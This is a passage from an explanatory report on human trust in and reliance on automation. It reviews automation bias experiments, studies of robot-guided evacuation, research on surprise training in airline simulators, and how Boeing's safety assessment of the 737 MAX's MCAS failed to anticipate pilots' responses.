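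In the first experiment, the monitor missed 6 of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on 6 others. Students who used it estimated that it was about 82% accurate, both at noticing events and at recommending responses, when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on it too much, following an average of 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions.

Students who thought the monitor gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). The correlations don't support the opposite conclusion in Skitka's discussion, that students who considered the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors. They also don't show that doubt protected anyone, because a student who follows a wrong instruction without noticing the mistake will report fewer wrong instructions.

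The second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in two-person crews. One group was told that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and map, and another was told that they had to. A third group was told to verify every instruction and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen.

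The prompt made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did a second crew member. Training made no difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. It did affect commission errors:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Can verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, though the taught group still followed more than 4 in 10 wrong instructions. Skitka reports that this group also did significantly better than the group that was only told to verify. That is doubtful, because results varied so widely within each group that the gap of 0.72 could easily be chance. There is good evidence that the full lesson works better than ordinary training, but weaker evidence that explaining the errors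 helps more than just telling people to verify.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also concluded in the published version that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that people can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but get no cue when the system misses an event. To catch the event, they have to keep watching the gauges while also working the joystick. The participants were students doing a simplified task, but Skitka notes that automation bias also remained a problem in a parallel NASA study of pilots in two-person crews.

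### Telling people when to doubt a tool

A warning can also describe the conditions in which mistakes are likely. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) gave air traffic controllers a tool for detecting aircraft on conflicting paths. It was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Some of the controllers were told about this weakness beforehand.

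As intended, the warned controllers trusted the tool less in the traffic where it was weaker, but they did not perform better overall. They reported more real conflicts but also more that did not exist. In signal detection terms, they lowered their criterion without becoming more sensitive. That change may be worthwhile, since a missed conflict can kill people and a false one may only cause an unnecessary change of course. But telling the controllers to be more cautious, without any information about the tool, might have had the same effect.

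The warned controllers were also more likely to say that they accepted the tool's judgements without question. This was usually appropriate, because the tool was usually right. Perhaps the warning about one kind of traffic reassured them about the rest. Among unwarned controllers, those who trusted the tool more also reported accepting its judgements more readily, but Masalonis found no such relationship among the warned controllers. Training that changes trust may therefore not change reliance.

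A later experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration had a better result. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (*Traffic Flow Management Tools*, 2017) asked 16 people with no experience of the job to reroute flights around storms. Participants had four minutes to reroute five flights, and looking up the details of each alternative route took three seconds. A tool recommended routes using one of two algorithms, each of which worked well for traffic in one direction and badly in the other. In the direction an algorithm handled well, its top recommendation was the best available route for four of the five flights, but in the other direction it never recommended the best route.

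Half of the participants saw three extra slides explaining which algorithm suited which direction, and kept a reference card. The screen showed both the algorithm and the direction before each scenario began. The trained participants said they relied on the tool much more when it was reliable than when it was not, while the others said they relied on it about equally either way. The two groups chose equally good routes when they had few other duties, but the trained group chose better ones when busy. The groups scored similarly without the tool, so the trained group was probably not just better at the task.

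The improvement was at most a few per cent of the score, and each group had only eight people. But it is plausible, because checking takes time. When participants had time to spare, they could look up the alternatives and correct a bad recommendation themselves. Under pressure, knowing in advance when the tool was good let them save their checks for the flights that needed them. The 2003 experiment may have missed a similar benefit if that benefit appeared only when the controllers were very busy.

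Woroch and colleagues chose to describe the tool's reliability in words rather than as a percentage. They cite a 2002 laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an 80% reliable aid about 80% of the time. These participants did poorly because, like Ben, they rejected the right number of answers but not the right ones. An accurate reliability figure can therefore make people's decisions worse if they don't know which answers are likely to be wrong.

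### Disclosing limitations to the public

The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues also tested how much people gain from learning about an AI model's limitations before they use it. The researchers divided participants into five groups. One saw no examples of the model's predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's prediction.

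A check after the introduction suggested that people had understood the disclosure. But the disclosure made no clear difference to their overall trust in the system after the analysis accounted for how trusting they were beforehand. It shifted their ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples. This affected how closely the ratings matched the model's real performance, but only for three of six performance benchmarks when people rated trust and four of six when they estimated accuracy.

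The set of 15 cases people saw and the introduction they received beforehand explained nearly equal shares of the variation in trust ratings, with 6.4% for the cases and a further 5.4% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered far more. In their analysis, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust ratings were calibrated, and the introduction added about 3%. This comparison exaggerates the role of experience. Calibration here is the distance between a person's rating and the model's performance, and that performance differed between sets, so the sets would have explained much of the variation in calibration even if everyone had given every prediction the same rating.

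The experiment also measured only judgements. Participants never had to decide whether to act on a prediction, so the results cannot show whether the disclosure would have led anyone to seek a doctor's opinion or ignore a false reassurance.

### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

To benefit from a warning, a person has to remember it at the right moment, recognise that the moment has come, and have the time and skill to do something else. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and could easily have pressed a different button. They probably failed because they were busy with the joystick and did not look at the gauges, or did not take in what they saw. Johnson and colleagues' teams may have recognised the pilot's failures, but that did not help them get a message through. Woroch and colleagues removed the hardest step by showing on screen, before each scenario started, whether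 the tool was reliable.

Real systems seldom give such clear signs of when they are likely to fail. A useful briefing would at least name the condition that causes trouble, a visible sign of it, and what to do instead of relying on the system. For the conflict detector, controllers might learn to check by hand any aircraft that has left its flight plan. They would still need to practise the manual check until they could do it quickly. The practice could perhaps be unannounced, like the surprise training that some airlines give their pilots. Bahner and colleagues found that experiencing failures in practice adds something to a warning, which also suggests that a briefing alone is not enough.

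A defender of calibration training could reply that steady trust is valuable even if it doesn't improve immediate performance. Johnson and colleagues point out that people can lose trust in a machine quickly and may struggle to regain it. Woroch and colleagues add that users who lose trust may switch a tool off, and then they have no chance to see it work well. In the drone experiment, the pilot's failures, including the mixed one, lasted at most 31 of the 200 minutes of missions, so a crew that gave up on the pilot after its first mistake would have lost a teammate that worked properly most of the time.

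This is a reasonable argument, but neither experiment could test it. Johnson and colleagues' teams had no other pilot to turn to, and Woroch and colleagues deliberately prevented participants from switching off the tool. It is also unclear whether the steady trust was calibrated, because nobody compared the teams' ratings with the pilot's actual reliability. A sharp fall in trust may be the more accurate response to a hijacked pilot that flew towards the enemy while reporting that it was on course. A better test would give crews a manual alternative of known quality and record whether those with steadier trust kept using the pilot when it was the better choice and took over when it was not.

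## A robot guide in a virtual maze and in a smoke-filled building

The drone crews needed their unreliable pilot, but a person leaving a burning building can ignore a robot guide. Engineers at Georgia Tech studied whether people do so when the robot has just led them badly. They tested this first online and then in a real building with smoke and an alarm. Many online participants stopped using the robot, while everyone in the main experiment in the building followed it. The difference may be due to fidelity, which is how closely a simulation reproduces the real task, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

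### Two timed mazes

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments, with 106 and 129 participants, run through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person steered through two office-like mazes with the arrow keys and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. The robot either went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. It behaved the same way in both mazes, but participants did not know this in advance.

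The first experiment offered a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and ran out after 90. The second replaced the bonus with a pretend emergency in which participants "survived" only if they got out before an on-screen countdown ended. In both, participants read beforehand that people without a robot usually did better than people with a bad one, so anyone who had just followed a bad robot had a reason to go on alone.

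The researchers recruited until 30 people had followed each kind of robot through the first maze. These are the numbers who chose it again for the second:

| Robot's behaviour in the first maze | Bonus maze | Emergency maze |
|---|---|---|
| Led straight to the exit | 25 of 30 (83%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Wandered, then found the exit | 21 of 30 (70%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Stopped at a dead end | 21 of 30 (70%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

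Self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance in both experiments, much as one wrong diagnosis had sharply lowered trust in the Berlin life-support task. The correlation between saying that one trusted the robot and choosing it was 0.745 in the emergency maze but only 0.422 in the bonus maze. Of the 42 people in the bonus maze who chose the robot again after poor guidance, 20 said that they had not trusted it or that trust had played no part. Many were curious, and some thought that a poor guide was better than none. Only about half of the participants named money as their main motive.

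Two features of the design probably make the link between failure and distrust look stronger than it is. Participants answered the trust question about the second maze after finishing it, so those who had used a bad robot again had already seen it fail twice. The drop in trust was also a response to failures that the researchers had selected for being easy to notice. After pilot tests, they had excluded four other kinds of failure because people took too long to recognise them or never did. Some pilot participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that was endlessly searching for the exit.

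### The staged fire

The experiment in the building came later but was published first, in Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. They did not know that an emergency was coming or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. The robot led half of the 26 people in the main experiment straight to the conference room, but with the other half it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

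Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights. Its arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, not the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 participants followed the robot. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) explains that the researchers had predicted from their online results that people who had seen the robot err would not follow it. Only 13 people had seen it err, but when all 13 follow, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 75%. Chance therefore does not explain the difference between the results in the building and those online.

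Another 16 people were in small follow-up groups that had stronger reasons to doubt the robot. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, give the size of two of the groups, and Computerworld reported some of the outcomes. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Subtraction gives the remaining entries in the table.

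| What participants saw | People | Followed | Waited beside the robot | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot led them well | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot wandered | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot broke down earlier | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In some of these sessions the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. (The 2018 paper counts 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure as following or standing by the robot, one more than these totals allow.)

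The dark room was partly blocked by furniture and had no visible exit. Four of the six people the robot directed there did not go, compared with one of the other 36. The groups are too small for the exact rates to mean much, but people seem to have responded much more to an error in front of them than to one they had seen a few minutes earlier. Waiting beside the robot would still have been a poor response in a smoky building.

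### Whether following was a mistake

The 26 people in the main experiment may not have trusted the robot too much. The back exit was real, and smoke filled the hallway they had entered through. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room may still give the right directions to a fire exit. Wagner and colleagues consider the possibility that participants saw no connection between the two tasks, although most participants reported noticing the robot's earlier mistake.

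The experiment shows that what people had seen of the robot made no difference to whether they followed it, since all 13 people in each group did. They may have thought less of the robot that wandered, but the results could not show this because everyone followed the robot anyway. The experiment also could not measure discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, because the robot pointed to the same exit for everyone. The evidence for overreliance comes mainly from the people who had heard that the robot was broken and the few who headed for the dark room.

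Asking participants about trust was not very informative. Of those asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues interpret this as people inferring their trust from what they had just done. Few had noticed the exit sign. Participants who saw only one way out had not weighed the robot's advice against an alternative, so following it may not have involved trust.

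### Does stress explain the reversal?

Calm simulations may understate how much people rely on a system under pressure. Georgia Tech's account suggests the robot became an authority figure once time was short. Wagner and colleagues point to earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions, possibly because of stress hormones. If so, an organisation that tests a warning system on relaxed volunteers could wrongly expect people to override it in a crisis.

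However, the evidence that stress was the cause is weak. The smoke experiment was a simulation, and its participants gave it low scores for realism. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Participants followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, which is hard to explain if fear was their main reason.

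When the researchers turned the maze task into an emergency, the share of people who went back to a bad robot fell from 70% to about 52%. The comparison is imperfect because the emergency maze also used a different robot and a more prominent timer. But it doesn't support the idea that a greater sense of danger makes people more forgiving, at least when the danger is imaginary.

Timing might also explain the reversal, since maze participants decided whether to use the robot before they set off, while people in the building decided with the alarm sounding. The robot's mistakes differed too. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, describes a 2015 online experiment that largely removes both differences. A robot led people through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through another room. They then read that a fire alarm had gone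 off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. After direct guidance, 71% of 56 people followed the robot to an exit, compared with 24% of 58 after the detour. The reversal therefore persists when people choose during the emergency and the robot's mistake is much the same.

That leaves several other explanations:

- **The people.** The online participants were adults in their early thirties on average, nearly all from the United States. The building study recruited at Georgia Tech, where students may think more highly of robots, or of experiments run by their own university.
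- **The alternatives.** The virtual office showed a clear exit sign, and the instructions said that people could take any path they liked. Across all versions of that experiment, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot used the nearby marked exit. In the building few people noticed the sign, and the familiar way out was full of smoke.
- **Politeness and physical presence.** It may be harder to walk away from a machine in the same room, especially for someone whom a researcher has asked to follow it. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the bin when a robot beside them told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video. In another, 15 people thought that a robot asking to enter a locked dormitory might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in.

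Neither of those last two experiments involved an alarm, so they suggest that a physical robot can get people to comply without an emergency. The robot's presence is therefore at least as good an explanation as stress. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, since Wagner's slides report that people understood the robot's signals about equally well in simulation, on video and in person.

The loss of reliance in the virtual office was also easy to undo. When the robot displayed a promise, an apology or the words "This exit is closer" during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed a robot that had made no mistake. The robot's exit was in fact about as far away as the marked one. The same promise or apology made no significant difference when the robot displayed it straight after the detour. Because the result depended so much on one line of text at the moment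 of choice, it was unlikely to carry over unchanged to a real hallway.

### Later experiments

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) strengthened the finding that people follow a robot in a staged alarm. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, they set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people who did not expect one. About 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The study compared individuals with groups, and two ways of designing the robots, so it provides little evidence about whether an earlier mistake by the robot would have deterred them.

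*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, repeated an earlier evacuation experiment in a virtual reality copy of the building. An alarm sounded while participants were reading, and a robot tried to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one. Their exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched those of people in the physical building, which makes a simple contrast between simulated and real settings harder to defend. A headset may be immersive enough to produce the behaviour that a keyboard and a countdown did not. But the study compared two drills, and both could differ from a real fire in the same way.

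### Separating the explanations

None of these experiments varied stress while keeping everything else the same. One that did would recruit all its participants from the same pool and randomly assign them to a screen or a building, to a robot that had led them well or badly, and to an emergency or an ordinary request to leave. Everyone would choose at the same point, with the same exits in view. The most informative group would be the people in the building with no alarm. If they also followed a robot that had just got lost, stress could not be the main reason people follow it. If only those who heard the alarm followed it, the case for stress would be much stronger.

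These three factors make eight groups. Reliably distinguishing a following rate of 90% from one of 60% would require about 32 people per group, or 256 in all. Measuring calibration as well would require a larger sample, because the robot would have to point some people to a usable exit and others to a blocked one.

Some of the necessary methods already exist. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual tour in which a robot tells participants that they can use any exit and has them lead the way out of one building. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors just before a fire or a shooting. Participants who still follow it at least know that they could choose another exit. The equipment can also record grip strength and pupil size, which helps researchers check whether an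 alarm frightened participants instead of assuming that it did.

A physical version is harder to run. The same researchers point out that participants who believe a staged emergency is real may panic and hurt themselves, and that we may learn little about real emergencies from the behaviour of those who do not believe it.

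## Airline simulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Simulators that closely reproduce the cockpit let airline pilots rehearse emergencies safely, and regulators make pilots pass regular checks in them. Manufacturers also use simulators to find out what a fault in a new aircraft would do and whether pilots could cope with it. The two uses are connected because a manufacturer may count on a trained crew as a safeguard against a fault. Boeing did so when it assessed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

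### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In a 2013 experiment, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies in the form they had practised, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies occurred in ways they had not met in training.

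*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists the three emergencies: a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle; wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. When an event surprised them, pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly. Their responses also varied widely from pilot to pilot, whereas they had been nearly identical in the practised versions. A check that everyone passes in the same way can't identify the pilots who would struggle in a real emergency.

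The pilots knew the procedures, since they had carried them out correctly in the familiar versions. Geven's explanation is that drills give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in its many forms. To handle a fault, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a procedure and carry it out. A pilot who knows that the session includes an engine failure on take-off has completed the first three steps before it starts. After enough repetitions, the pilot may associate the procedure with the briefing and the moment in the flight rather than with the signs of a failing engine.

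The experiment does not show how much of the difficulty came from surprise, because the situations themselves may also have been harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) separated the two better by having airline pilots perform the same stall recovery both when they expected the stall and when they did not. In an account of this research for Delft University of Technology, Montague reports that surprise made procedures much harder to carry out correctly.

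French investigators criticised training on similar grounds after Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. They found that the exercises were repetitive and familiar to crews, and that training did not test crews' ability to react to the unexpected.

### What varied practice changes

A Dutch experiment published in 2018 tested a remedy on two groups of 10 airline pilots. They flew a moving simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Both groups practised for about half an hour, handling six engine failures on take-off, four rudder failures and four engine failures during a low pass over the runway.

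An instructor told one group of pilots what would fail and how to respond, and they practised the same rudder failure four times in a row. The other group knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it had been after the first run of each pair. The researchers gave this second group a mix of failures and varied the wind, the timing and the affected side of the aircraft.

In the main test, at a different airport, the right engine gradually lost most of its power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Landing was difficult because, below about 80 knots, too little air flows over the control surfaces to hold the aircraft steady against the uneven pull of its engines. Pilots naturally add power when an aircraft is slow and low, but at that speed more power from the good engine makes the aircraft roll further. A pilot could land by staying fast, or by using little power and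 descending steeply. Neither group had practised such a landing.

| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
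| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |

The difference in landings is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how quickly pilots named the rudder failure is less reliable, because only 12 of the 20 named it correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence that varied practice made pilots recognise failures faster. Varied practice did improve their understanding of how power, speed and control affect one another, which they could apply to a landing they had never tried. When the wind and the failed side change between runs, pilots learn the underlying principle because it is the only thing that stays the same.

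The pilots with varied practice had been slower to identify failures during training, so an instructor who judged the two programmes by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the worse one.

The benefit was also limited to what the pilots had practised. In a separate surprise test, the displayed airspeed gradually fell below the true airspeed, and the two groups did about equally well. Similarly, in the Berlin experiments, practice with one kind of failure did not protect people against another. The pilots' main test took place on the same day as the practice, so their experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until a pilot's next check.

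*The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (van Leeuwen, 2020) tested a similar approach on faults that disrupt an autopilot. Ten private pilots had to diagnose the problems without knowing what was coming, while 10 others faced the same scenarios with advance notice. The first group did somewhat better on new problems and the second on repeated ones, as van Leeuwen had predicted, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, and an experiment with 10 people in each group would miss a real effect of that size about four times in five. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the larger effect in the 2018 experiment.

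Other researchers have trained pilots to manage their own reactions. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, distinguish startle, such as the jolt from a lightning strike, from surprise, which lasts longer and results from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a trial with 40 two-pilot crews in which a briefing and one hour of simulator practice improved how crews handled a startling event at both low and high altitude.

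A general technique for calming down is less promising. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) used a video to teach one to 38 airline pilots. The pilots then flew a scenario in which they could use the technique, but only 18.4% used it, although they had just learned it. Many thought the method did not suit the scenario or their daily work.

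### How MCAS acted on one sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, was already high. To counteract this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

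The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, explains how the original version worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, its 2019 recommendation report. With a faulty sensor, the sequence was as follows:

1. The sensor reports a very high angle of attack, although the aircraft is flying normally.
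2. If the pilots are flying by hand and have retracted the flaps (the panels that extend from the wings at low speed), MCAS moves the stabilizer to push the nose down. On the accident flights, the first such movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds.
3. A pilot pulls back on the control column and uses the trim switches on it to move the stabilizer back.
4. The faulty reading persists, so 5 seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

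If the sensor were working, its reading would fall below the threshold as the nose dropped, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to its original position, ending the loop. But the pilots could not change a stuck sensor's reading with the controls, so the loop could continue until they switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

### What Boeing simulated

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Pilots assessed this hazard in an engineering simulator, where Boeing moved the stabilizer as far and as fast as MCAS could. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn beside them, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In 2016 it extended MCAS to flight at lower speeds, had pilots assess the hazard again, and kept the classification.

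The level determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so a mistaken prediction of how pilots would react could lead to weaker protection against the fault.

Boeing told the NTSB that the trials were about how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause. One test is enough if every cause looks the same from the cockpit, but a false angle-of-attack reading has additional effects because other systems use it. Boeing never simulated the false reading, so the pilots in its trials did not experience those effects.

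| | Boeing's simulator trials | The two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Boeing moved the stabilizer directly | False reading from the left sensor |
| Trim wheel turning, nose dropping, heavier column | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | Yes, from around lift-off |
| Alerts that the two sides disagreed on airspeed and altitude | No | Yes |

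Boeing also based the classification on assumptions about pilots. It assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately retrim to relieve the forces on the column and follow any memorised procedure that applied. Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB was therefore concerned that other manufacturers' aircraft might have the same weakness.

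Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. But MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently, stopping and then starting again after the pilot had corrected the problem. Like the unfamiliar emergencies in the 747 experiment, this was a known failure in a form that was harder to recognise.

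### What the crews faced

One of the three crews that encountered the fault landed safely. On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20° higher than the right.

The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on with manual trim.

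A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day with the same sensor fault. They countered the first two movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disables MCAS. When they retracted the flaps, the movements resumed, more than 20 of them in six minutes. The pilots countered nearly all of them with the trim switches but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

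The FAA then expanded the runaway stabilizer procedure in the flight manual to describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and tell pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59° higher than the right one. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second nose-down movement. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

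On all three flights, the pilots responded differently than Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The crews had to work out which problem to tackle first without help from any onboard system. The first Lion Air crew's success shows that recovery was possible, but relying on pilots to recover offers little protection if it works on only one flight in three.

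### Changes to assumptions, tests and training

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also called for better methods of testing such assumptions and cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Up in the Sky's *FAA buigt zich over nieuw Boeing-type* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the FAA was still reviewing Boeing's proposed changes to the alerting and angle-of-attack systems. The FAA (2026) stated that it approved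 the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, in August 2026 after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts.

The largest version, the MAX 10, followed on 20 October 2026 and was the first airliner to meet the full requirements of the 2020 law. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly certified 737s must have the improved angle-of-attack and alerting protections from October 2027, and airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The changes include a system that deals with false angle-of-attack readings, to address the original fault, and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings, to reduce the distraction that came with it.

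The MAX 10 programme included more than 2,000 hours of flight tests. That total is a poor measure of whether the tests covered the right combinations of faults and alerts, since a few minutes in a simulator with a false sensor reading would have shown Boeing's pilots the alerts that its earlier trials left out.

Simulator trials that use only test pilots could make a fault look safer than it would be in service. In an experiment with 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed readings, compared with 43 seconds for airline pilots. The 20-second difference is longer than one 10-second MCAS movement and the 5-second pause that followed a pilot's correction combined.

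The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX accidents and in 2024 published a method for predicting crew errors. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) added guidance on choosing pilots who represent those who will fly the aircraft. Manufacturers can adopt these methods but are not required to.

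Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has also proposed changes. FlightGlobal quotes its warning that the crew responses manufacturers assume may differ from those observed, and that such differences could invalidate a safety assessment.

Progress on alerts has been slower. In a report published by the FAA (2024), the agency's human-factors advisers urged that research on standards for advanced alerting systems begin as soon as possible and said the research might take several years. The NTSB had asked for design standards in this area five years earlier.

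Regulators had started to change pilot training before the MAX accidents. By 2018, training for startle and surprise was about to become mandatory, and airlines were preparing to train pilots in fully developed stalls. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* that full-stall training required better simulators, because the software had to reproduce how an aircraft behaves once it has stalled. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that procedures cannot cover every situation in increasingly automated aircraft, and that training should also make pilots more adaptable.

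### The case for simulators

The 747 experiment also suggests that drills work well for the emergencies they reproduce, since all 18 pilots correctly handled emergencies that they would rarely, if ever, meet in service. A study of 173 real mechanical malfunctions in US Air Force fighters supports this. Pilots had rehearsed 83 of the malfunctions in full, and they made effective decisions in 68 of those 83 cases, or 82%. Practice was associated with better decisions in these malfunctions, but not in those that arose in circumstances the pilots could not have practised.

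The long-term safety record is consistent with this. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* credits training with significantly improving safety, and cites a fall from 40 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period. But aircraft, engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control also improved over those decades, so the record can't establish how much training contributed.

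In a review of 75 accidents in which crews lost control after an upset, such as a stall or an extreme bank, the Flight Safety Foundation reports that faulty recovery technique made 11 worse. Perfect technique could therefore have helped directly in about 15% of these accidents. Training pilots to notice the danger sooner might have prevented others, including some of the 27 stalls.

Researchers can measure the value of simulators more precisely for routine skills than for emergencies. *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* describes comparing trainees who learn only in the air with trainees who also use a simulator. If 5 hours in the simulator replace 2 hours of flying, each simulator hour saves 0.4 hours in the air. The transfer of skills can also be negative. If 5 hours in a poor simulator teach habits that take 10 extra hours of flying to correct, each simulator hour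 adds 2 hours in the air. Nobody can run the same comparison for an engine fire or a false stall warning near the ground, because the test would endanger the trainees.

Boeing's trials missed the problem because of what Boeing chose to simulate, so the MAX accidents don't show that simulators are unsuitable for finding design faults. The NTSB recommended testing pilots' responses more thoroughly.

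### Handling a failure and trusting the automation

Most of this research measures whether pilots can handle a failure, not whether their trust in automation is calibrated. An engine failure doesn't involve advice that a pilot could accept or reject, as participants could with the wrong instructions in the NASA studies of automation bias. A pilot could be excellent at recovering from stalls and still leave a faulty autopilot on too long, or switch off one that works properly.

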